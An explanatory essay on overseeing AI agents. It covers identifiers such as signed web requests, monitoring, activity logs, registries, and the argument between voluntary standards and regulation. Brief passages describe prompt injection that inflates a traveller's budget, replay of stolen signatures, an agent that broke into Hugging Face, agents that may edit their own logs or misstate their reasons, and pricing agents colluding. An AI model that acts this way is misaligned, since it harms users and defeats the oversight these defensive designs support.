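# Voluntary standards and regulation for AI agents, and the power that oversight infrastructure gives its operators

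## AI agents, their oversight, and the choice between voluntary and binding rules

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing websites, buying goods or running code, with little human direction. Overseeing agents means identifying them, monitoring what they do and keeping records of it. Companies can do this under a voluntary standard, which is a published specification or code of conduct that no law requires anyone to follow, or under regulation, which is a set of rules that a public authority makes and backs with penalties. Both need oversight infrastructure, the technical systems and organisations that carry out this oversight and decide which agents to recognise. Whoever runs this infrastructure can turn agents away, and so has some say over who gets to use one.

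### The parties to a plane ticket

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to do so. An image classifier has very little agency, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday has much more. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents differ from chatbots because they interact with services such as flight-booking websites as well as with their users. They also differ from ordinary software because they can work from a vague request and don't need the task spelled out.

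*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, and its inclusion criteria provide a practical test of what counts as one. A system had to do most of its work without continuous supervision and handle under-specified instructions across different tasks. It had to be able to change things in the world as well as talk about them, and to pursue a high-level goal by making at least three calls to outside software on its own. An agent that can act on "get me to Lisbon on Friday, as cheaply as you can" meets all of these conditions, because it has to search, compare, choose and pay.

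In the ticket example, the user is the traveller who gives the instruction. The developer is the company or person that built the agent or the model inside it, and the deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to users. One company often does both, but Microsoft, for example, has deployed OpenAI's models in its own products. The airline or booking site is the service provider, which operates a website, tool or programming interface that the agent uses. There may also be a compute provider, which rents out the computers on which the agent runs.

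These parties see very different amounts of an agent's activity. The deployer runs the agent, so it can see all its inputs and outputs. The airline sees only the requests that reach its own site. A compute provider can at least see how much computing its customer uses.

Real purchases can involve more companies than this. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a November 2026 purchase that involved five. An agent from the start-up Booked AI found, paid for and ticketed a flight on a major airline. The travel-technology company Travelport supplied the airline's offer, Basis Theory kept the card number in a vault where the agent could not see it, and Mastercard checked the payment against the flight and amount that the customer had approved. Purchases by agents are still rare. Uber completed 320 million rides and deliveries in Halloween week 2026,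 and agents accounted for 500 food orders and four ride requests, according to UA.News' *United Airlines to restrict flight bookings via AI agents*.

Three kinds of oversight apply to the ticket purchase. An agent identifier, a signal attached to the agent's actions, shows the airline that it is dealing with an agent, and sometimes which agent and on whose behalf. Real-time monitoring lets the deployer or the airline flag or stop a bad action as it happens, such as a payment far above the traveller's budget. An activity log, a stored record of the agent's inputs and actions, helps an investigator work out what went wrong and who should be held responsible.

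In 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to tell from the traffic whose agent it was. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. It became clear that the agent was OpenAI's only when the two investigations were connected.

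### From published specification to legal penalty

Trade law clearly separates voluntary rules from binding ones. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* defines a standard as a document from a recognised body with which compliance is not mandatory, and a technical regulation as a document with which compliance is mandatory. These definitions cover goods, not services, so they would not govern flight booking, but the same distinction can be applied to services. In practice, most rules for AI agents fall somewhere between the two.

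Among voluntary efforts, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation. Singapore had published a governance framework for agents a month earlier. Companies can choose whether to adopt the controls Singapore recommends, but as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes, they remain legally accountable for what their agents do either way.

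A company can use contracts to make its own rules on AI agents binding on customers without legislation. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines barred outside AI agents from booking flights for travellers. Its website terms now require written permission for any agent that searches, books or buys there, and its contract of carriage, the agreement that comes with a ticket, lists agent-made bookings among those that United will cancel without notice. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* adds that United had not approved any third-party agents.

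Liability is another way to give a voluntary code some weight. A legislature can keep a standard voluntary but treat companies that follow it more leniently when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues give two American precedents in their 2024 paper. Under the health-privacy law HIPAA, regulators can reduce fines or audits for companies that comply with standards for removing identities from data. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shielding companies that follow good security practice from private lawsuits. In the ticket example, a traveller who ran her own agent with a proper identifier would face less liability for its mistakes than if she ran it without one. According to *AI Identity* (2026), however, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April that year.

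The largest example of regulation is the European Union's AI Act, which mixes binding and voluntary rules because it relies on industry standards and codes of practice to define its obligations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because AI providers keep wide discretion and help write the standards, which could dilute the constraints on agents. Legislatures can also turn a voluntary standard that companies already use into a legal requirement, which is called codification.

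### The argument about power

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and eleven co-authors presented *Visibility into AI Agents* at a conference in June 2024. Most of the paper is about identifiers, monitoring and logs. A short passage near the end covers power, with three sentences on the case for voluntary standards. That case deserves a close reading because much depends on steps that the paper covers quickly.

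The argument begins with agents that users run themselves. When a traveller uses a large company's agent, that company can attach an identifier, monitor the booking and keep a log. But a traveller can also download a model and run it on a rented server or at home, or combine pieces from several companies, none of them important enough alone to justify oversight. A criminal might choose this route because no deployer is watching.

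Compute providers and service providers can still exert some pressure. A compute provider can notice a customer running agents on a large scale, since that uses a lot of computing, and ask for proof that the customer has oversight measures in place. It would be unlikely to notice one agent buying one ticket, and an agent on a home computer has no compute provider. The airline, or any other service provider, can refuse agents that lack an identifier from a deployer it trusts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could get around this by using the ordinary website and imitating a person, but they expect that many users would prefer the convenience of an interface built for agents.

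Both of these measures give power to whoever operates them, though in different ways. A handful of compute providers dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to "monitoring much of society". A provider with poor security could also expose the data it had gathered to attackers.

There are many service providers, such as websites, and no single one can see much, so the danger comes from many of them refusing the same agents. If the useful services accept only agents from certified deployers, users come under strong pressure to switch to those deployers, whatever they think of them. A certified deployer might log far more than it needs to, because a government demands it or because the industry has captured its regulator. Its agent might also work badly in the user's language. Chan's blog post on the paper, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, describes the result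 as users locked into agents that do not serve their interests.

Chan and colleagues argue that if the market of deployers is heavily concentrated, relying on it further could make system-wide failures worse. The severity of this risk depends on how many deployers are certified. The 2025 index offers partial support for the concern. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of their 30 agents depend on models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. However, this shows concentration among model developers. The companies that package those models into agents are more varied, and a certifier (an organisation that vouches that an agent or its deployer meets a standard) could in principle approve many of them.

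The 2024 paper suggests exploring voluntary standards for adopting oversight measures as one way to reduce these risks, because voluntary standards would let people experiment and find out when and where the measures are worthwhile. It leaves mostly implicit how such standards would limit the power of those who run the oversight infrastructure. Presumably, if no law makes airlines demand certification, some will go on accepting uncertified agents, and a traveller who dislikes the certified ones can still use her own with those airlines.

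Voluntary standards have two serious limits. They might not reveal malicious use, because someone who sends an agent to buy tickets with stolen cards will not volunteer an identifier. Also, not everyone will follow them. Incomplete adherence hurts identifiers more than it hurts some other measures, since an identifier is only useful if other parties recognise it, as Chan and his co-authors pointed out in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the same difficulty, that agent providers may not converge on common standards or abide by them.

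There is some evidence on what companies do when left to themselves. For 21 of the 30 agents they reviewed, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. They suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Because they worked from public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, some of the 21 may disclose more than their makers have documented. Still, the finding is discouraging for anyone relying on companies to follow standards voluntarily.

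Chan and colleagues expect that what people learn from using voluntary standards will help to codify them later. The proposal would look naive if it offered the standards as a permanent substitute for law. The paper does not address a problem with codifying them, however. If the law required airlines to refuse agents without certification, the pressure towards certified deployers, which voluntary standards were supposed to relieve, would return with a legal penalty behind it. The voluntary period provides time and information, but whether it also leaves power less concentrated in the long run depends on what kind of rule is codified and who does the certifying.

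### Who obliges, and who checks

United's ban also complicates the argument because no law required it. The airline cited security risks, including exposed login details and unintended purchases, and warned that an agent checking in for a passenger could break federal rules. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, also said, "I don't want to create another middleman." In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt read the policy as an attempt to keep control of the booking process. A company can use an oversight rule to keep out a competitor for its customers without a regulator's help.

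Companies currently differ on whether to allow AI agents. Southwest has opened its flight listings to ChatGPT users. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. A traveller whose agent United rejects can try another airline, but only because the companies disagree, and voluntary standards don't guarantee that they will continue to. If every airline freely chose the same certifier, a traveller whose agent it rejected would have about as little choice as if a statute had named that certifier.

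Who obliges companies to comply with rules for AI agents is a separate question from who runs the system that checks compliance. The obligation can come from a business partner through a contract, a court through liability, or a regulator, or there may be no obligation.

China has built a national identity system for AI agents in which the state does the checking. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. It ties each agent to a verified person or company without revealing which one to the businesses the agent deals with. The Ministry of Public Security holds the identity and a second agency, the State Information Center, holds the link to the agent, so only a legal authority that compels both can identify who is behind an agent. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations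 involved in the system, and they acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can get around this separation. The design does not itself force every service to check, and services that do not require this kind of accountability may accept an agent's requests without the credential.

The European Union has nearly the reverse arrangement, in which a public authority imposes the obligation and industry plays a large part in deciding what meets it. Mastercard's role in the Booked AI purchase is different again, because it is a private company that checks payments as a commercial service. Mastercard could still become a gatekeeper, meaning a company or authority whose refusal shuts an agent out of many services at once, because an agent that the card networks refuse to serve would struggle to buy from any airline, even one willing to sell it a ticket.

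## How agents are identified, monitored and logged, and who sees the data

An airline or card network has to recognise an agent before it can turn it away, and the web's older methods of recognition are unreliable. Browsers and other programs that visit a site send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. The sender can write anything in it, and agents that drive a Chrome browser often send Chrome's string. Sites also compare a visitor's network address with lists that companies publish, but companies that rent servers may share addresses, and the addresses change.

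An agent's developer could instead agree on a secret password with each site, but Cloudflare pointed out in May 2025 that this would take a separate password for every website the agent might visit. Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors and filters traffic for the sites, proposed that agents sign their requests cryptographically, a method it called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives a recent version. One of the two works for Cloudflare and the other for Google. Their text is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, so details may change.

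### Signing a request

Web Bot Auth relies on a pair of keys, which are two long, linked numbers. The deployer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures but not to forge them.

Suppose that a deployer with the web address agent.example runs the agent that buys the Lisbon ticket, and that the airline's site is airline.example. The deployer first puts its public key in a file at a fixed place on its own site, the key directory. After that, each time one of its agents contacts a website, the agent's software signs chosen parts of the request and adds three extra lines, or headers. The request that submits the booking form might look like this, with the long codes cut short:

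```
POST /book/lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796126400; expires=1796126700;
                 keyid="q7Rk...vX0"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mZ4t...9w==:
```

The `Signature-Agent` line gives the address where the airline can find the deployer's keys. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers: the method (POST, for submitting a form), the name of the site, the page, and the `Signature-Agent` entry. The two times, counted in seconds from the start of 1970, make the signature valid for five minutes from noon Greenwich time on 1 December 2026. The airline uses `keyid`, a fingerprint of the public key, to find the right key in the directory. The tag marks the signature as made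 for Web Bot Auth, and the last line is the signature itself.

The airline's server fetches the directory at agent.example, or uses a saved copy, finds the key with the matching fingerprint and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if someone has altered anything the signature covers, or if the five minutes have run out. Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish a failed check from one they could not complete, for instance because the deployer's directory was offline.

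A site can also have the network in front of it check an agent's signature. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a service in which Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, does the check and the site's owner decides whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key for a public key at agent.example signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a web address, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If sites block that address, the fraudster can move to another, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this. It is meant for honest deployers who want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

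The signature does not identify the human user either. Meunier and Major leave user identity out of the protocol, and they warn that a key belonging to one person would let sites track that person around the web. They also leave out proof of delegation, which would show that one party has authorised another to act for it. In one of their examples, a user's agent works through a remote browser, which runs on another company's servers. Both can sign the same request. The site can then verify that the browser passed on a request carrying the agent's signature, but it has no proof that the agent authorised the browser to act.

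The protocol has weak points even as proof of who holds the key. A minimal signature covers only the site's name and the `Signature-Agent` entry. Anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. Signing the method and the page as well, as in the example above, limits this reuse. But the body of the request, which holds the passenger's name and the fare, stays outside the signature unless the deployer adds a separate code computed from it. Meunier and Major make that code optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. That is reasonable for a search crawler but looks like the wrong default for an agent that spends money.

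The connection between agent and site is encrypted, so to copy a signature, an attacker would normally have to break into one of the systems that handle the request. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote to the task force's mailing list that he and a colleague feared the method might not be secure enough for this use. He proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it.

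A stolen key is harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to revoke it. The deployer can only delete the key from the directory and wait for sites to discard their saved copies. The sample directory in the draft allows sites to keep a copy for a day. If the airline saved its copy just before the deletion, it could go on accepting requests signed by the thief for nearly 24 hours.

Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major stress that a site can infer nothing from a missing one. The sender may be a person or an agent that has never adopted the method, so an airline that refused all unsigned requests would also block its human customers. Google was signing only some of its agents' requests in May 2026 and told sites to keep relying mainly on the older checks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*.

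### Signed agents, registries and agent cards

A signature only ties a request to a web address, so somebody still has to decide which addresses to trust. Cloudflare does this for its customers. It has long kept a list of verified bots that work for the companies that run them, such as OpenAI's web crawler. In August 2025 it added a category for agents that take instructions from the public. Lee's *The age of agents* sets three conditions for a "signed agent": an end user generally directs it, the platform it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it follows Cloudflare's policy for the category. Deployers apply through a form. The first members were ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and the remote browser providers Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare planned to let its larger customers allow or block the whole category with one security rule.

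The signature on an agent's signed requests usually belongs to the platform, so thousands of users can look identical to a website. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts Cloudflare's example of an imaginary personal assistant, Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. A shop cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase, because it dealt only with Ezra. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords through Ezra can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

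The signature can be made more specific in two ways. Amazon plans to give each company that builds and runs agents on its AgentCore service its own key, instead of using one key for the whole service. Sites could then tell those companies apart, but not their users. The other approach keeps the shared agent and adds a code for each account behind it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that sites on Cloudflare can now act against a single account through a "Hashed User ID". A hash is a scrambled code that stays the same for the same input, so in principle a site could recognise a user who had caused trouble before without learning their name, though it would have to trust whoever assigns the codes.

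Cloudflare has also proposed a format that anyone can use to publish a list of agents, called a registry (*Beyond IP lists*, 2025). A registry is a plain text file with one web address per line, each leading to an agent's keys. A site can check signatures against several registries at once, so an airline could combine Cloudflare's list with one that a travel association keeps, or write its own. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a newer draft, adds a way to notify sites when an agent joins or leaves a registry. It also allows registries that only authorised sites can read, which keeps a business's list of partners private but would make it hard for a deployer to find out that a registry had left it off.

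The format does not favour any list, but Cloudflare's own directory has a large head start. In November 2026 it had more than 800 bots and agents and about 50 new applications a week. A site that adopts the directory unedited lets Cloudflare choose which bots and agents get in, which could make the company a gatekeeper.

Each entry can lead to a card that describes the agent. The fields in the draft by Guerreiro and colleagues include the agent's name, a contact address, the purpose of its visits, its expected requests per second, and whether a user's instruction or an automatic schedule starts it. The deployer fills in the card, and nearly every field is optional.

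The "agent cards" that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 could hold much more information than the card in the current draft. They could record safety-test results for the underlying model, past incidents, the tools the agent can use, the goal its user has given it, and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator received reports of an agent running a scam, it could match the agent's identifier to its card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. The draft's card would mostly give that regulator an email address. An airline selling a ticket would want to know how much the agent may spend and who authorized the spending, and the draft has no field for either.

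### Whose permission the agent has

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies and researchers how an agent should prove that it is allowed to take a particular action, how to tie its identity to the person who approved that action, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. It also asked how to apply "least privilege", which means granting no more access than a task needs, when nobody can fully predict what the agent will have to do.

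It is hard to decide in advance how much permission an agent needs. Suppose a traveller lets an agent search for flights to Lisbon and make one payment of up to €250. If the cheapest way to arrive on Friday is to fly to Faro and then take a train, the agent also needs to pay a railway, and the traveller would have to widen the permission halfway through the job. Granting wide permission at the start avoids the interruption but leaves more room for mistakes.

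NIST's first project covers agents that work inside companies. It excludes agents that arrive from untrusted outside sources, which are the airline's whole problem. NIST may turn to agents that individuals use later. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, explains why consumers are the harder case. People commonly give an agent their own password, so the agent's login looks like the traveller's, and nobody can tell from the account afterwards which of them bought the ticket.

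Companies already have better options than password sharing for their own agents, such as OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without the password. Work on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its user is still at an early stage. A NIST publication concludes that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one, which seems right.

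In October, NIST followed with ten principles for agent identity, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. More than 600 responses to the February paper shaped the principles. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

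### Checking actions as they happen

An agent with a valid identifier and proper permission can still do the wrong thing, so someone has to monitor it, and the deployer is best placed to do so. Chan and colleagues expect the monitoring to be automatic, since agents act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. Automatic checks work best for clear rules. In the ticket example, a deployer could block a form that sends the traveller's passport number to a site unrelated to the trip, or a second purchase when she asked for only one. The checks would struggle to catch a badly chosen flight, because no simple rule defines one and she may only discover the mistake at the airport.

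Deployers could also watch for agents gaining a lot of influence by moving large sums or starting many other agents, and pause them until the user confirms. Banks similarly freeze a card after a suspicious payment.

Deployers can monitor activity in real time without keeping the data they check. In 2024 some cloud companies already offered not to log business customers' use of language models, while still screening it for abuse as it happened. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. The difference between screening data and storing it matters a good deal to a business that worries about its secrets.

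A deployer that monitors only its own agents will miss some problems. If twenty online travel agencies each use an agent to set prices, the agents could drift into raising the Lisbon fare together. Each deployer would see its own agent responding to the market, as it should. The collusion would be visible only when the twenty prices were compared, and Chan and colleagues suggest that monitors look for correlated price movements as a warning sign.

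Correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a rise in fuel costs would also push up all twenty fares. An investigator also needs to know which agents dealt with each other and what they exchanged. That takes identifiers and data from many deployers, who may be competitors. Anyone could collect advertised fares from public websites, but not privately negotiated ones. Financial regulators already pool data this way. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. Nobody yet does this for AI agents, and whoever did would hold a great deal of information about other people's business.

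The networks in front of websites come closest, since they see the same agent visit many sites. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) concedes that identity alone does not guarantee good behaviour and announces continuing checks on the bots the company has verified. Cloudflare checks whether they respect robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site wants bots to avoid, and whether they slow down when a site replies that they are sending too many requests. These checks would not detect an agent that followed both rules while fixing prices.

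Monitoring also has to lead to action. An oversight layer is software that sits between an agent and the services it uses, checks each action the agent proposes, and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Such a layer was among the most frequent requests when NIST invited comments on securing agents, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Commenters also asked for live monitoring that can undo an agent's actions, and for human oversight that increases with the risk.

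The filings called for the layer to be deterministic, meaning that it applies fixed rules and gives the same answer every time. This is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message to trick the agent into following them. A page might cause the language model to treat the traveller's budget as €2,500. A separate program that refuses any payment above €250 never reads the page, so the trick cannot affect it.

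An oversight layer can still fail in several ways. It controls only the actions that pass through it, and an agent that runs on the traveller's own computer under her own account may have other routes to the airline. Some actions, such as editing a file, are easy to undo, but cancelling a non-refundable ticket is expensive. Asking a person for approval works only as long as that person considers each request. NIST compares the danger to an attack in which criminals send a victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one without thinking. If the agent asks about every search, the traveller will soon click "allow" on the payment too. One remedy the blog post mentions is a "flight plan", which she approves once at the start.

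### What goes into the record, and who keeps it

Activity logs let people investigate what an agent did after the fact. Chan and colleagues treat the level of detail as the main choice. A brief log of the Lisbon booking might record only that the agent bought a ticket for €212 on 1 December. A fuller log would record each significant action, such as every form submitted and every payment. A complete log would hold every page the agent read, the flights it rejected and its reasoning. Only the complete log would show that a hidden instruction on a web page had steered the agent to a particular airline. It would also hold whatever else the agent came across, perhaps including the user's calendar and email, and it would cost the most to store and analyse.

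Deciding how long to keep the log is just as hard, even where the law sets a minimum. The traveller may dispute the charge weeks after the agent has finished. Some harms take far longer to show. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company's hiring agent, whose bias might become clear only over years of decisions. The company might have replaced the agent several times by then, passing its memory to each successor, so an investigator would need to combine the logs of all of them.

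The deployer's log shows why an agent acted, and the service provider's log shows what the action did on its site. Neither log is much use for assigning responsibility if nobody can match the two, which was the difficulty after the attack on Hugging Face. A shared identifier in both logs would let investigators match them.

An investigator also has to know that nobody has edited the log, including the agent, which may have access to the computer that stores it. Booth and colleagues asked for ways to make logs tamper-proof and to record what an agent intended as well as what it did. Recording intent is harder because an agent's account of its reasons may be inaccurate, even if the deployer stores it securely.

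Chan and colleagues suggest giving each party only as much access to the logs as it needs. A researcher might get totals and averages, a safety team might get records without names, and a regulator might get a particular user's full record if it can show a compelling need. The full record still exists, so these limits depend on the deployer or a court enforcing them.

A compute provider has much less information. It knows who its customer is, how many machines the customer rents and for how long, and usually how much data goes in and out. That is enough to spot a very large operation. But before it could demand the proof of oversight that Chan and colleagues propose, it would have to determine that the machines are running agents. Heavy computing alone does not show this, because the same machines might be answering chatbot questions or rendering a film.

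Compute providers can do crude oversight with little effort, but oversight becomes more intrusive as it becomes more informative. To learn more, the provider would have to look inside the customer's systems, and it could then infer sensitive things about the people the agents serve. A cloud company that also supplies the model can see roughly what a deployer sees, because the agent's inputs go through its own service.

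### Who learns what from one ticket

Suppose the traveller uses an agent on a company's website. The company rents its computers from a cloud provider and signs its agents' requests with Web Bot Auth. The airline's site sits behind a network such as Cloudflare's. A card network checks the payment against the flight and amount she approved, as Mastercard did in the Booked AI purchase.

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn | Could it stop the purchase? |
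|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Her instruction and budget, every page the agent read, the flights it rejected, the booking | Little, until the agent has finished; later changes to the flight go to her or the airline | Yes, before the request leaves, or by pausing to ask her |
| Airline | The flight, the passenger's details, the web address in the agent's signature | Her instruction and budget, and what else the agent considered | Yes, by refusing the request or cancelling the booking |
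| Payment firm | The cardholder, the amount, the seller, and the flight and amount she approved | How the agent came to choose that flight | Yes, by declining the payment |
| Network intermediary | The requests to the airline's site, whether the signature is valid, and the same deployer's traffic to other sites on its network | Her instruction, and anything the agent does outside that network | Yes, by blocking the request before the airline receives it |
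| Compute provider | Which company rents the machines, and how much computing it uses | Normally the ticket, the traveller, and the fact that an agent is involved | Only by suspending the deployer, which would stop all of its agents |

Four of the five could stop this purchase, but on different grounds. The deployer can compare the ticket with what the traveller asked for, and the payment firm can compare it with what she approved. The airline and the network intermediary mostly know only whose agent it is, so if they block agents by identity, they will stop good purchases as readily as bad ones.

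The intermediary's power is easy to overlook because it acts in the airline's name, often through settings the airline never touched. In July 2026, Cloudflare's *내 사이트, 내 규칙* ("My site, my rules") announced that from 15 September every website new to its network would block agents by default on pages with adverts, though owners could change the setting. An airline that joined after that date, ran adverts beside its fares and kept the default would block the traveller's agent without anyone at the airline having decided to.

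If she ran the agent on her own computer, she would be the deployer and could keep, edit or delete the full log. Unless she set up a key and signed the agent's requests, the airline and its network would again have to guess from the user-agent string and the network address. The payment firm would be the only company that could compare the purchase with what she had approved, and only if she had paid through a service that asks for approval.

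## The case for voluntary standards, and who writes them

Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the current draft of Web Bot Auth, and no law requires an airline or a deployer to use it. Much of the infrastructure for overseeing agents is emerging this way, as specifications that companies write and can choose whether to adopt. Chan and colleagues (2024) spent three sentences on the argument for voluntary standards. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the argument in a full law review article, though it covers AI in general.

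Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, want private standards bodies to write most of the detailed rules for AI. They don't claim that this would work perfectly. They follow the economist Harold Demsetz, who thought it a fallacy to reject an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. So they compare actual standards bodies with actual regulators on four dimensions: how centralised the decisions are, who takes part, how quickly the rules can change, and how well the rules work across borders.

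For lack of space, they mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation, in which a public authority prescribes what companies must do. This makes the contrast sharper than it is in practice, because the European Union's AI Act relies on standards for much of its detail.

### What the engineers know

People who build AI systems know a great deal about how those systems fail, and regulators struggle to hire them. Mueller and Yoo cite salaries for new AI PhDs that had reached $800,000 by early 2024. Regulators would also need many kinds of experts, because someone who understands automated driving may know little about medical diagnosis or agents that book flights. A standards body doesn't have to hire these people, because companies send their own engineers, who can also report what works in practice. A company that helped write a rule may also be more willing to follow it in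 earnest.

The case for voluntary standards applies well to AI agents, because few officials could settle technical questions such as whether a signature should cover the body of a web request or how long a site may keep a saved copy of a deployer's key.

But the same knowledge lets companies write rules that suit them. A large firm can steer a standard towards a design that is cheap for it and expensive for smaller rivals, and outsiders may not notice. Big companies employ full-time standards staff who can answer every proposal, while a consumer group may not be able to spare one person. Some choices that look technical are also choices about values. Mueller and Yoo give the example of a test for bias, which has to assume that some level of discrimination is tolerable. Deciding whether an agent must ask before it spends money is also a choice about values, since it determines who bears the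 cost of a mistake.

Mueller and Yoo reply that industry captures regulators too. They cite a study in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. They add that AI companies rarely want the same thing, since chip makers, cloud providers and developers of models and applications compete over their shares of revenue. United's dispute with outside agents is an example. But companies check one another only where their interests differ. If every deployer would prefer activity logs that nobody else can read, competition among them won't give the traveller access to her own logs.

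Mueller and Yoo's better reply is to change how standards bodies reach consensus, which does not require unanimity. If civil-society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a proposal, the other 85% can still declare consensus, provided they have made a genuine effort to consider the objections. Requiring consensus within each group separately would prevent this. Mueller and Yoo also want money and technical help for groups that cannot afford to take part.

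Supporters of voluntary standards admit that some existing bodies fall well short. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have written dozens of AI standards. Independent experts can take part only through national bodies, each with its own membership rules, and the main standard on managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs to read. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which is developing Web Bot Auth, anyone can join the mailing list. The argument from expertise is much stronger for open bodies like this one.

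### Revising the rules, and trying them out first

Laws also take a long time to change. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would have a particular use, and then had to rework the draft when it turned out that ChatGPT could be used for almost anything. Both the Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the amount of computing that goes into training a model to decide which developers had extra duties. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with considerably less computing for training. Both measures allowed their thresholds to be changed, but only through formal procedures.

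Private bodies can move faster. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common way for agents to connect to tools, got new versions in November 2025 and July 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the July version breaks with the earlier design, especially for services that run on many servers at once.

Writing standards quickly has drawbacks, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge. In the 1980s ISO planned a complete set of network standards in advance, with the backing of many governments, and the result was too complicated for practical use. The Internet Engineering Task Force waited for working software before it approved anything, and the internet runs on its protocols. A hurried safety standard could be worse than a failed one, because companies might adopt it and wrongly believe they are safe. Quick procedures also exclude people, since groups with the fewest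 staff miss short comment periods.

Voluntary standards also let companies try several methods before anyone commits to one. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to a local network, until Wi-Fi beat it on range and speed. Standards bodies compete as well. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other web pioneers grew tired of the slow pace at the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). By contrast, a company bound by a regulator's specification must follow it until the regulator changes it, even if the company finds a better method.

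Regulators could avoid that problem by setting a result and leaving the method open, as they do with limits on air pollution. Mueller and Yoo object that AI risks can rarely be reduced to a number. That is true of some risks from agents but not others. Whether an agent chose a good flight would be unworkable as a legal test, but a law could require that a site be able to trace an agent to a responsible deployer, and let companies compete over how to do it.

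A more serious objection to relying on experiments is that companies run the profitable ones. Mueller and Yoo concede that a standard that makes products work together spreads by itself, while a standard against bias costs money and may bring no early return. They expect the threat of regulation, existing liability law and bad publicity to supply some of the missing incentive. MCP is the first kind of standard, since both the agent and the airline benefit when they can communicate. An agent identifier is closer to the second kind, because most of the benefit goes to the airline and to investigators. The disclosure gap that Staufer and colleagues found in 21 of 30 agents fits this pattern. During a voluntary period, companies will probably learn a lot about connecting agents but less about overseeing them.

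### Reach across borders

A law normally applies only within one country, but a specification published online can be used anywhere. A deployer that follows one widely accepted standard can build one agent instead of a different one for each country. Mueller and Yoo admit that AI needs shared standards less than the internet did, because an AI system can follow local rules without breaking anything elsewhere. Agents are closer to the internet in this respect, since an agent in Toronto that books a flight on a Portuguese airline has to use the same protocol as the airline.

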